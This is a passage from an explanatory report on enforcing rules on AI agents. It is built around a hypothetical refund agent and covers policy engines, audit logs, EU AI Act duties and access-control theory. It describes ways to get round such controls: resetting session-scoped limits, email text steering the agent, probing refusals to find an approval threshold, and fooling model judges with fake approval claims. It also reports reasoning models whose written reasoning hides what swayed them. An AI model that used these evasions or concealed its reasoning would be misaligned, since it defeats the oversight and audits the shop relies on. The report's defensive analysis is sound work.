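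The amount already refunded is harder to get right because it changes. If GetOrder also returns that total, the gateway may check an outdated figure, because another agent could issue a refund between the lookup and the call. The gateway also cannot reliably add up past refunds itself. Under AWS's *Temporal policies*, each condition covers only the last 24 hours of a single session, so a customer who received $900 last week could get another $400 today. The software that calls the gateway also chooses the session's identifier and can reset the count by starting a new session, so AWS warns against relying on such limits to stop a determined caller.

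This is less of a problem for an ontology's precondition because order.refunded is stored with the order, whichever session or agent last changed it. The shop could get the same protection from an ordinary check inside its refund service. Either way, the check has to read the current record, and the payment and the new total have to take effect together.

#### Analysis, reads and rules that don't fit

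Because Cedar is narrow, AWS can translate a set of Cedar policies into mathematical formulas and search them for mistakes, such as a rule that can never permit anything or one that permits everything. It can also compare two versions of a policy set. In one AWS example, an editor adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. The change looks stricter, but the analysis finds that the new version allows more orders. InfoQ notes that rules that use session history can't be analysed this way. The shop can analyse its $500 limit, but not the version with a manager's approval.

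Reading data through the gateway also takes a tool call, so a policy can refuse it, for example by letting only certain roles call GetOrder. If the shop offers a general SQL tool, though, the policy receives the query only as text, and the database has to determine which customers' records it would return. The gateway also hides tools that its policies would always refuse. These controls don't affect an agent that can reach the same data another way.

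AWS offers a service that translates written rules into Dogwood and sets aside those it can't translate. A rule that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest can't be translated because it doesn't name an action to test. Nor can a rule to remove Social Security numbers before saving a note, because the policy engine can refuse a call but can't edit one. The service checks that each translation is valid, but the rule's owner has to judge whether the translation means what she intended.

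### Salesforce and Microsoft

Some companies already keep a typed model of their business in the software where their agents work. Salesforce's customer database has objects, fields and links between records, much like an ontology, although Salesforce doesn't usually call it one. An administrator can attach a validation rule to an object, which blocks any record that breaks the rule from being saved. If the shop put its price rule on Order, the rule would apply to agents, salespeople and bulk imports, whereas Palantir's submission criteria cover a single action type. However, the rule is checked when the record is saved, so the shop would have to save the new total before paying, or the payment could go out before the check.

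Agentforce, the agent product that Salesforce launched in 2024, puts a model on top of this database. People who build agents with it describe topics and write instructions in ordinary language, which guide the model but are not enforced. The database enforces user permissions and validation rules, though the code behind an action can run with wider access than the user has. In October 2025 Salesforce announced Agent Script, a language that combines instructions to the model with conditions and steps that ordinary software carries out. For example, a builder can use it to make a refund action unavailable to the model until the customer has passed an identity check.

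Salesforce made this change largely because models were unreliable at following long lists of instructions. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that Agentforce's chief technology officer, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, had said models began to skip instructions when given more than about eight. One customer, the home-security company Vivint, had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. Vivint and Salesforce fixed this with a trigger that sends the survey automatically.

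Vivint's agent had left out a step it was supposed to perform, and no attacker or forbidden action was involved. A system that only permits or refuses calls can't correct an omission, because there is no call to permit or refuse. Moving the step into ordinary code corrects the problem but reduces flexibility, since someone has to foresee each situation in which the step should happen.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced Fabric IQ as a preview feature of its data platform, Fabric. In what Microsoft calls an ontology, a builder defines types of business entities and their relationships, and connects them to tables the company already has. An agent can then work out what a question about late orders refers to and which tables hold the answer. Permissions on the underlying data, not these definitions, determine what the agent can read. Fabric's data agents, which answer such questions, only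 run queries that read data.

The ontology in Fabric IQ can also hold rules, but as Microsoft presented them at launch, they trigger an alert or another process when the data meets a condition. With such a rule, the shop could alert a manager that the refunds on an order had exceeded its price, but only after the customer had received the money. To prevent the refund, a company has to put the check in whatever system issues it.

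### The systems compared

The entries for Agentforce and Fabric IQ describe the products as of late 2025.

| System | Unit of permission | Knowledge of business state | Coverage of reads | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server with OAuth | A tool's arguments and the token's scopes | None, unless the server's own code looks it up | Whatever the server offers, if its developer checks scopes for it | The server's developer, and whoever runs the authorization server |
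| Claude Code | A tool, the text of a command or a file path | None, unless a hook looks it up | File tools and familiar commands; the sandbox covers other programs | Users, project developers and administrators |
| AgentCore Policy | A tool call through the gateway | Arguments, login facts, the time and up to 24 hours of one session | Calls to read tools behind the gateway | Security, compliance or operations teams |
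| Salesforce Agentforce | A record, a field or an agent's action | Current records, when the database saves a change | User permissions, unless an action's code runs with wider access | Administrators and agent builders |
| Microsoft Fabric IQ | The underlying data | Broad, but used for answers and alerts, not to block changes | Permissions on the underlying data | Data owners; ontology builders write the definitions |
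| Palantir's Ontology | An action type | The current user and the objects passed to the action | Object types in scope that the user may view; submission criteria don't apply | Action builders, with a reviewer where the company requires one |

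## What an ontology's logs record and leave out

Vendors claim that an ontology makes an agent auditable as well as limited. Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on Palantir's Ontology, and an auditor later asks about the $900 refund for the desk. No single record answers all six of her questions: what changed, who asked for the change, which rule allowed it, what information the decision rested on, why the agent chose that amount, and whether the software had refused any earlier attempts.

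### Three records of one refund

As before, the control layer rejects the agent's first call, a manager approves the refund, and the second call succeeds. The only difference is that IssueRefund now has a fourth parameter, which references the manager's approval record.

The chat transcript contains the customer's email and the agent's replies. It is the best evidence of what the customer asked for and what the agent told him, but it is weak evidence of what happened to the money, because an agent can report a refund that never took place.

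A trace records the agent's work step by step. In OpenAI's *Tracing*, a trace covers the model's responses, its tool calls and any work it passes to other agents, with the inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step. The auditor would find both calls there, along with the error from the first and whatever the agent had looked up about the order.

The third record is an entry in the action log, a structured record that the Ontology writes when an action succeeds. Based on the fields in Palantir's *Action log*, with invented values and readable names in place of internal identifiers, the entry might look like this:

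```
[Log] IssueRefund
  action type version   7
  timestamp             2026-11-12 14:03:05 UTC
  user                  refund-agent
  edited objects        Order A-1042
  webhooks              payment request 5519
  reverted              no
  amount                900                 (optional)
  reason                "arrived damaged"   (optional)
  approval              AP-311              (optional)
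  order.price           1200                (optional)
```

The optional lines appear only if the shop has chosen to log them. The refused call has no entry at all.

| Question | Chat transcript | Trace of tool calls | Action log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | What the agent told the customer | The call and the tool's reply | The order's key; the amount only if the shop logs it |
| Who asked? | The customer, as far as the email identifies him | The session, and the login if the developer records it | The login that submitted the action |
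| Under which rule? | The instructions, if the transcript includes them | Whatever an error message mentions | The version of the action type |
| On what information? | The email and the conversation | What the tools returned to the model | Properties of the order and the approval, if the shop logs them |
| Why? | The agent's explanation to the customer | The model's responses, perhaps with its written reasoning | The reason, if the shop logs it, in the model's words |
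| What did the software refuse? | Only what the agent mentioned | The refused call and its error | Nothing |

### Palantir's action log

The log is part of the ontology. Each action type has its own log object type, and each successful submission creates one object of that type, linked to everything the action edited. In Palantir's example, a user who closes ten alerts at once creates one log entry with ten links. The shop's auditor can start from order A-1042 and follow the links to every logged refund on it.

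A builder can't remove the required fields. They record the submission's identifier, the action type and its version, the time, the user and the keys of the edited objects. They also record side effects, including which webhooks the action called, which notifications it sent and who received them. If someone later reverts the action, the entry also shows who reverted it and when.

The version number goes up each time someone updates the action type. If the shop raises its limit from $500 to $1,000 in October, the auditor can tell which limit applied to a refund, as long as she can still find the old definition.

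Parameter values, such as a refund's amount, are optional in a log entry. An entry with only the required fields would show that the agent ran IssueRefund on order A-1042 but not how much it paid. The Clark–Wilson model, a 1987 account of how businesses protect their data from improper changes, requires a log from which an auditor can reconstruct each operation, and this entry would lack the amount needed to do that.

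A builder can also log properties of an object passed as a parameter, even if the action doesn't change them. The desk's price and the amount on the manager's approval are worth logging because someone may change them later. Parameters that accept several objects don't support this option, so an action that refunded many orders at once couldn't log each order's price this way.

The log's timestamp may differ from a time that the action writes into the data. For data in Object Storage V2, the timestamp marks when the action prepares to write its edits, while a refund date filled in from the current time marks when the action started. The two are five seconds apart in Palantir's example. Palantir's *How user edits are applied* adds that objects which an action reads outside the step that generates its edits may change while it runs. If the manager withdrew her approval in those few seconds,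 the refund could presumably still go through, and the log might contain a copy of an approval that no longer existed.

Someone has to switch on the log for each action type. The shop can also require logs for an object type such as Order, and then an action that edits orders won't work without one. Turning off edits for the object type removes this requirement, so the shop has to restore it when it allows edits again. Foundry doesn't create entries for actions that ran before logging began.

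Logging can also fail later. Palantir documents a warning that appears when the log's object type no longer exists and Foundry has stopped recording entries. The wording suggests that the action itself may still run, so a lack of entries doesn't prove that the shop's agent made no refunds.

The log also omits any change made outside an action type, such as a direct write to the dataset behind the orders. Changes made through an action type are logged whichever client submits them, so an agent that runs IssueRefund through the API creates the same kind of entry as a clerk who clicks a button.

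### Records that fill the gaps

Edit history covers some of those other routes. Once someone turns it on for an object type, it records every direct edit a user makes to an object of that type, according to Palantir's *Enable user edit history*. If a clerk changes the refunded total on an order without running IssueRefund, the auditor can find the change in the edit history.

Neither record covers changes that arrive through a data pipeline. If someone raises the desk's price to $5,000 in a product database that feeds the ontology, the edit history will not show the change. If the shop logs the price with each refund, the auditor will at least see the $5,000 and can ask where it came from.

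Palantir's *Edit History* calls this record an "immutable audit trail" because end users, such as the clerks and the refund agent, can't alter or delete it. But anyone who can turn off tracking for the object type can permanently delete its entire history after a warning, so the record isn't protected from a careless or dishonest administrator.

The action metrics are the first place to look for refused calls. Palantir's *Action metrics* describes counts of successes and failures over the last 30 days, with failures grouped by cause, such as invalid parameters or a user who doesn't meet the security criteria. It says the history of individual runs covers seven days, while Palantir's *AIP observability* says 30. Some customers built their own records before these metrics existed. In the forum thread *Log failure of Actions & FoO*, a developer describes adding code to each function to catch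 errors and save them as objects, and complains that it is hard to maintain.

Refused attempts can change how an auditor interprets a successful action. If an agent tries to refund $900, then $600, and then succeeds with $499, which needs no approval, the action log contains only the $499 refund, which looks ordinary. The refused attempts show that the agent, or someone manipulating it, was looking for the approval threshold.

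The platform's audit logs are broader. Palantir's *Audit logs* describes them as a record of user activity across Foundry, available to security teams within about 15 minutes. Palantir's *Audit log categories* includes categories for failed permission checks, ontology data loaded by a request, and the inputs and outputs of language models. The auditor can use these to see which customers' records the agent opened, even if it changed none. The category for failed checks covers permissions, so the shop should test whether a refund that breaks the price rule also appears there.

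More detailed logs can expose restricted data. Palantir's *Log permissions* warns that service and trace logs can contain prompts, model outputs and customer data, and that the markings that protect the original data don't carry over to the logs. A clerk who can't open a customer's file might be able to read parts of it in a trace.

The records can also be hard to connect. In *How to trace ontology edits back to AIP Logic Function runs*, a builder on Palantir's forum could see the prompts and edited objects for a given run of an AI function, but couldn't find a way to trace an object with an error back to the run that had changed it, even with edit history turned on. Auditors usually need to trace in that direction because they start with the error. The shop could make this easier by logging a run identifier as a parameter of IssueRefund, as long as the agent's software, not the model, supplies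 the identifier.

### Evidence that a rule was applied

Suppose the $500 limit existed only as an instruction in the prompt, and the agent refunded $400. The transcript would show that the model had received the rule and that the refund complied with it, but not whether the rule had any effect, since the customer may simply have asked for $400. If the model wrote that it had checked the limit, that statement would be the auditor's only evidence of the check.

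With a precondition, the log entry is evidence that the refund passed the check, because a refund that failed would have no entry. Foundry doesn't list the result of each test in the entry, but the auditor can sometimes work out how the refund passed. A logged refund of $900 is over the $500 limit, so it must have passed on the manager's approval. That inference depends on the logged amount, the text of version 7 and Foundry having enforced that version as documented.

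The vendors are right that an instruction alone can't provide this evidence, but they sometimes overstate what an ontology adds. The shop could also number its prompt versions, store every transcript and record the login behind each call. An ordinary refund service that checked the price and wrote a log entry in the same transaction would give the auditor equally good evidence of the check. An ontology makes such records more uniform, because every action log has the same required fields and links to the same business objects. This is considerably more convenient for a company with hundreds of kinds of transactions.

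### Why the agent chose $900

A refund of $300 would have passed the same tests, so the preconditions don't explain why the agent chose $900. The model itself supplied the reason in the action log, "arrived damaged". A trace shows what the model read and wrote before the call. Google Cloud goes further and says traces let developers see "exactly why an agent made a specific decision". If the email contained a hidden sentence about a manager's approval, the auditor would find it in the trace and reasonably suspect that it mattered. But she couldn't tell from the trace whether the agent would have acted differently without it.

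Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit something that influenced the answer, so it may not supply the missing explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

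Both models date from early 2025 and quiz questions differ from refunds, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent. The experiment still shows that reasoning can look complete while leaving out what decided the answer. If the shop has kept the agent's full input, its auditor could use the same method by rerunning that input several times in a test environment, with and without the suspicious sentence, and comparing the refunds. She would learn more from this than from the agent's own account, but only if the shop still has the same model and the data its tools returned.

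### Whose name goes in the log

The action log's user field contains the login that submitted the action. According to Palantir's *Authentication and authorization*, an outside agent can connect either with a signed-in person's token or as a service user (also called a service account).

If the agent uses a clerk's token, the log contains the clerk's name. The action log's required fields don't distinguish a refund she entered herself from one the agent issued while she was at lunch. The entry shows whose authority the agent used, and a manager who treats it as proof of who made the decision may blame the wrong person.

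When an agent runs as a service user, the log records the program but not the person who set it to work. Microsoft's agent platform has a similar arrangement called shared authentication, in which everyone who uses an agent connects to a tool under the same identity. If ten clerks share the refund agent, the action log records the same user for all their refunds.

Which arrangement a company has isn't always obvious. Palantir's authentication page recommends a service user for Microsoft Copilot Studio, but its configuration guide says Copilot Studio supports only the method that issues tokens on behalf of users. A company that connects Copilot Studio to Palantir can check by running a test action and seeing whose name appears in the log.

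The platform's audit logs can supply some of the missing information. One category identifies the outside application behind a request, which could separate the agent's refunds from the clerk's own. Another lists the people on whose behalf a service user acted. An investigator has to check this category because the main user field contains only the last caller in the chain. She may also need more than her own company's export of the logs. Palantir usually omits actions that involve only service users from these exports, because service users don't belong to any organisation. It includes them if the service user is for an outside application that only the company that registered it uses.

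The Model Context Protocol doesn't solve the problem by itself, because its authorization rules don't currently require an agent to have its own credentials, according to WSO2, which sells identity software. The shop can get clearer records by registering each agent as a separate application and logging, as a parameter, the name of the clerk who started the task. That name has to come from the clerk's login, or the field will have the same weakness as approved_by.

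### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and some AI in products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I. The shop's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, while an agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall within the first.

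The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a minimum set of log contents, which includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

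A record of successful actions may well be too narrow for identifying risks. If a hiring agent repeatedly tried to open medical records and the software refused each time, the attempts would be relevant, but an action log like Palantir's would omit them. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a system to record why a model chose a particular output.

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, says otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Thirty days of run history would therefore be too short for a high-risk system if the history contained events that the Act requires to be logged. Palantir lets customers choose how long to keep an exported copy of the audit logs. Its worked examples use 90 days, which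 would also be too short if the export were the only copy.

None of these duties applies yet. Under an EU regulation of July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If those systems are intended for use by public authorities, their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

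The EU cited delays in technical standards as one reason for the later dates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by then, on quality management. So companies designing an agent's logs now have to decide for themselves which events Article 12 covers.

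## What access-control theory says a typed action layer can guarantee

The closest precedent for the action type comes from accounting. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on the military's need to keep secrets, while businesses had more to fear from fraud and error. Their model describes how a company can stop authorised users from corrupting its data. Several professional and government bodies responded to the paper by sponsoring a three-day meeting that October, which is recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

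### The Clark–Wilson model

Clark and Wilson call data whose correctness a company must protect "constrained data items". The shop's include prices, refunded totals and approvals. Users may change this data only through transformation procedures, which are programs like IssueRefund. Before a procedure goes into use, someone must certify that it leaves valid data valid. The shop's data is valid if it satisfies every invariant. An invariant is a statement that must hold after every change, such as "the refunds on an order never exceed its price".

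An integrity verification procedure checks whether the data is valid at a given moment. Suppose it finds on Monday morning that no order has refunds above its price. If every transformation procedure preserves this invariant, it still holds after the first change, the second, and every later one. This proof by induction holds no matter who chose the procedures or why. A misled agent can still waste the shop's money, but it can't refund more than an order's price. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, relies on an argument of the same form, which a language model writes and the proof checker Lean verifies.

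The induction fails if even one procedure can break the invariant. Suppose the shop refunds $900 on the $1,200 desk, and a buyer later uses another action, EditPrice, to correct the desk's price to $800. IssueRefund worked as intended, but the order's refunds now exceed its price. On Palantir's platform, someone has to notice that EditPrice needs its own test.

The system must also keep a list of permitted triples, each of which names a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it:

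```
(refund-agent,  IssueRefund,    orders from the online shop)
(m.okafor,      ApproveRefund,  approvals for the online shop)
(t.reed,        EditPrice,      furniture prices)
```

The third part matters if the company also has physical shops, because permission to run IssueRefund would otherwise let the online agent refund shop orders. In an ontology, a company can usually get the same effect with a precondition on the order.

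#### Untrusted input

Data from outside the protected system, such as the customer's email, is an "unconstrained data item". A procedure that accepts such data must turn every possible value into valid data or reject it. The arguments of an agent's tool call are also unconstrained data items, since an email can influence all of them.

The shop's version of IssueRefund fails this test. Suppose the agent asks for a refund of minus $300 on the desk. The total stays below the price and the amount is below $500, so both preconditions pass, and the refunded total becomes minus $300. If the payment system ignores negative payments, the agent can then issue three refunds of $500 without a manager's approval, and the customer receives $1,500 for a $1,200 desk. The shop also needs a precondition that the amount is above zero. A reviewer who tried only plausible refunds would probably miss this.

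Valid data can still be false. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a way to carry security facts between an agent's controls, which can guarantee that a fact came from an authorised source, but not that the source was right. Clark and Wilson's answer was to compare the records with the world. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that they treated a company's data as a model of the enterprise, which staff can check by counting the stock and the money. Vendors describe ontologies in similar terms, but a schema doesn't perform this check, so the shop would have to compare its refunded totals with its bank statements separately.

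#### Separation of duty

Whoever certifies a procedure, or decides who may use it, may not run it. Otherwise a developer could remove the price check from IssueRefund, approve the new version and pay herself. The triples must also divide sensitive work between users. For example, the shop's agent may request a large refund, but only a manager may approve it.

Agents make it harder to tell whether two parties are separate. If the refund agent runs under a manager's login, it may be able to approve its own requests. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies Clark and Wilson's separation of duty to agent memory. Before stored text can gain more authority over an agent, at least two independent sources must support it, and they must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains. By that standard, a second copy of the same model reading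 the same email is a poor substitute for the manager's approval.

| Clark–Wilson requirement | For the shop | In an ontology such as Palantir's |
|---|---|---|
| Only certified procedures change protected data | IssueRefund is the only way to pay a refund | Action types, if the company closes other routes |
| A list of users, procedures and data | The agent may refund online orders | Permissions and preconditions |
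| Proof that every procedure preserves every invariant | Someone checks EditPrice as well as IssueRefund | A person may review changes, but need not prove anything |
| Regular checks that the data is valid | A nightly job compares refunds with prices | A separate job that the company has to build |
| An append-only log that can reconstruct each operation | The log includes the amount and the approval | Available, but the company has to configure it |
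| Certifiers may not run what they certify | The developer of IssueRefund can't issue refunds | The company has to assign permissions this way |

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Later models of access control differ mainly in which facts a decision may use. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and roles to people, so a new flight controller gets the permissions that all flight controllers have. Attribute-based access control applies a rule to properties of the user, resource, request and circumstances, such as the amount of a refund or the time of day. Relationship-based access control follows links between people and things, so it could let a clerk refund only orders from customers assigned to her.

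Preconditions most resemble attribute-based rules, although one that checks the user's group is role-based. If the product lets preconditions follow links between objects, an ontology also suits relationship-based rules because it already stores those links.

These models determine whether a request is allowed, while an action type also defines what happens once it is. IssueRefund, for instance, updates the refunded total. In this respect, an action type is closer to a Clark–Wilson transformation procedure than to an access rule.

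### Whether a right can spread

A precondition determines whether a single request is allowed. The shop may also want to know whether a series of permitted requests could give the refund agent a power it should never have, such as approving refunds. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no method can answer this kind of question for every system.

They represented a system's permissions as an access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. A row is thus a list of capabilities, which are rights to use particular resources. In their example, Sam creates two files, lets Joe run the first and lets him read the second. Leaving out the empty columns for Sam and Joe themselves, the matrix is:

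| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Commands change the matrix. Each one tests whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed list of steps, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy rows and columns. For example, this command lets an owner share a file:

```
CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
  if    own in (owner, file)
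  then  enter read into (friend, file)
```

A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that didn't have it. Sam can always share his own files, so we want to know what could happen without his help. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted users like him from the matrix first. Nobody left in the matrix owns Data, and only an owner can share a file, so Joe can't pass on his right to read it. This is easy to see because the system has so few commands.

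#### Why no general method exists

The proof shows that commands like these can imitate any computer program. It uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Suppose the tape holds the symbols W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is reading the second cell in a state called q. The proof represents this as a matrix with one subject for each cell of the tape:

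| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Each symbol is a "right" that a subject has over itself. The "own" rights keep the cells in order, and "end" marks the last one. Suppose the machine is in state q, reads X, and must replace X with Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command checks that s2 has X and q and that s1 owns s2. It then deletes X and q from s2's cell, writes Y there and puts p in s1's cell. If the machine moves past the end of the tape, another command creates a new subject.

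The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. A method that could always tell whether a right can leak could therefore also tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

The result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, as the example of Sam and Joe shows. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single step, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the analysis of how hard this restricted case is, which they describe in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. If no command can create anything, safety is decidable, but deciding it may take an impractically long time. *Safety Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed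 Access Matrix Model* (2000) attributes the undecidability mainly to the matrix's expressive power and the unlimited creation of objects.

Safety is much easier to analyse in some realistic systems. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners can share access. For one well-known scheme of this type, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size.

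Rights in an ontology can be hard to spot because some are stored as ordinary data. If a manager can use an action to appoint a deputy, and deputies can approve refunds, the appointment record effectively grants the right to approve refunds. If deputies can appoint further deputies, that right could eventually reach the agent's service account, even though every appointment passed its preconditions.

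#### What types recover

Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, made a large class of systems analysable by giving everything in the matrix a type that never changes. Each command also specifies the types of its parameters. The method applies to systems in which rights only accumulate, and it depends on which types can create which. In the shop, a customer can create an order and an order can give rise to a refund, but a refund can't create a customer. As long as there are no such loops, an algorithm can find every right that anyone could obtain:

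1. Create one new object for each possible combination of parents, starting with the types that come first. Without loops, this process must end.
2. Run all the other commands repeatedly until no new right appears. This must also end, because the matrix is finite and rights never disappear.
3. Look in the relevant cell. If the right isn't there, no sequence of commands can put it there.

One object per combination is enough because objects with the same ancestry can take part in the same commands. The general problem is still NP-hard, so large cases may be impractical. If no command has more than three parameters, the running time is polynomial in the size of the initial matrix.

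An agent that can start other agents of its own type creates a loop. Sandhu says the analysis can be extended to such loops if the new object is no more powerful than its parent, though the paper omits the details.

The shop could use this method to check whether its refund agent could ever obtain the right to approve refunds. The shop couldn't use it to check the limits on refunds, because some of those limits depend on rights that expire after a fixed number of uses, such as an approval for one refund. A system in which rights only accumulate can't express such a right. Sandhu's method can ignore a deletion if someone can later restore the right, but that doesn't apply to a used approval.

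An ontology's types aren't enough to make its rules analysable, because preconditions can also compare numbers. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every policy with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, whether the policy ever blocks anything. The question becomes decidable under restrictions, which include counters that only go up and limits that are fixed numbers. The shop's rule doesn't meet the fixed-limit restriction, because its limit is each order's own price rather than a single amount, such as $1,200, for every order.

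These results concern predictions about what a system could ever do. To enforce its rule, the shop only has to check each refund request as it arrives, which takes one addition and one comparison. The same distinction applies to recent impossibility results about agents. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, proves that no method can determine for every agent whether it will always stay within a fixed set of permissions, but a control layer can still refuse each call outside that set.

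*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. This would matter for the shop if an action type accepted a script as a parameter. The control layer would then have to determine what the script does, which no check can do for every script.

### What a monitor can enforce

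Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a running program and stop it before it breaks a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and the shop's control layer are all examples. Such a mechanism has information only about what the program has done so far, not about what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

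A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in a single run and cannot be undone later. The rule that total refunds must not exceed the price qualifies because the refund that takes the total above the price breaks it. The control layer can refuse that refund.

A monitor can't enforce a rule that every approved refund must eventually reach the customer. If the money hasn't arrived, the shop could still pay it later, so the monitor can never identify a violation. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it delivers, but can't make it deliver. Vivint's missing surveys were also a case of a required action that a monitor can't force.

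With a 14-day deadline, the violation would occur at a definite moment, but the monitor still couldn't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The shop can meet the deadline only if some other software makes the payment.

#### Rules that depend on earlier calls

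A monitor can keep a record of past actions. *VIGIL* (2026) applies Schneider's result to agents and checks rules against the whole sequence of tool calls. The shop could keep a daily refund total for each customer to stop the agent from issuing a customer two $450 refunds on the same day. Ray shows that a counter for each recipient and day is enough to enforce this kind of limit if the date comes from a trusted clock. The refunded total on an order is also a counter, so the price rule needs no list of past refunds.

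Anyone implementing one-use approvals has to decide whether a failed payment uses up the approval. *Agenra* marks an approval as used before it runs the tool, so if the payment fails, the manager has to approve the refund again. Marking it first prevents two simultaneous calls from sharing an approval, which might happen with AWS's one-use pattern.

Widening a one-use permission can also block actions that the agent could take before. Suppose the agent has two one-use permissions, the first to refund order B and the second to refund order A, and the software always uses the first one that fits. The agent can refund A and then B. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either order. Refunding A now uses up that permission, and the remaining one covers only A, so the agent can refund A again but can't refund B. *Agenra* gives the same example with deletions instead of refunds.

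The record of earlier calls must also be trustworthy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rules that use more context from an agent's history can depend on content an attacker can write. The shop would then have the approved_by problem again.

Schneider also showed that several monitors used together enforce all their rules at once. The shop can therefore write its rules separately, but sensible rules for single calls may still miss what the user wanted overall. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent broke a rule about the user's overall consent in 22 of 60 runs, although each step was allowed. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that tracked how the steps combined eliminated the failures.

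#### Why information flow is different

Suppose the shop keeps a fraud score for each customer and doesn't want the agent's replies to reveal it. The agent reads a customer's file and writes, "We will look into this within ten days." The shop allows the agent to say ten days, and the reply doesn't mention the score. But the reply still reveals something about the score if the agent would have promised two days to an otherwise identical customer with a better one.

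Detecting an information flow requires comparing what the agent wrote to one customer with what it would have written to another, and a monitor can observe only the first. A rule against information flow is therefore a rule about a set of possible runs, so Schneider's monitors cannot enforce it exactly.

Pandey and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents. A monitor that judges one run at a time and never blocks a harmless run can't detect any violations of this kind, because each run is acceptable on its own and blocking it would count as a false alarm. They also tested nine language models as judges. The models approved almost everything when shown one action at a time, but flagged the problem when shown the two runs together. None of the six existing guardrails the researchers surveyed compares runs this way.

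Comparing runs works imperfectly for language models because their outputs vary by chance. The shop would need many replies for each score to tell a leak from random variation, and would still have only statistical evidence.

A stricter rule can avoid the problem. Schneider gives the example of a monitor that blocks all messages after a program has read a file. This is easy to enforce, but it also blocks harmless messages. In the shop, the agent couldn't answer a customer after seeing the fraud score. It is usually better to remove the score from the agent's scope, so that it can't affect the reply. If the agent needs the score to decide on refunds, the shop has to accept some risk that the agent's replies will reveal it.

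### The refund rules sorted

The guarantees in this table assume that every relevant change goes through the control layer and that the agent can't alter the facts the layer checks.

| Rule | Can the control layer guarantee it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only certain users and agents may issue refunds | Yes | The login and a list of permitted users |
| Refunds on an order never exceed its price | Yes | A stored total, and a matching test on every action that can change the price or the total |
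| A refund above $500 needs a manager's approval | Yes | A record that only a manager can create, for that order and amount |
| Each approval allows only one refund | Yes, with history | A mark that shows the approval has been used |
| A customer gets at most $500 a day without approval | Yes, with history | A daily total for each customer and a trusted clock |
| Every approved refund reaches the customer | No | Other software that makes the payment and retries if it fails |
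| Replies don't reveal the fraud score | Not exactly | A stricter rule, such as no access to the score |
| The customer's desk really was damaged | No | Evidence from outside the system, and someone to judge it |

The shop could ask another model to judge whether the desk was damaged, perhaps from a photograph, and make a positive answer a precondition. The control layer would enforce that precondition reliably, but the answer could be wrong. Ray tested 11 language models on judging whether requests were harmful. When Ray added a short sentence to each request claiming that an administrator had approved it, the share of harmful requests missed rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for 8 of the models. In another of Ray's tests, using a small model as a judge cut successful attacks on an agent from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the judge blocked 78% of the agent's calls.

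## Capability-based security and borrowed authority

The shop's preconditions check who is making a request and the state of the order, but not where the request came from. An agent working under a support worker's login has her right to refund any online order, and a sentence in a stranger's email may lead it to use that right. Capability-based security addresses this problem by changing what a program must present with a request.

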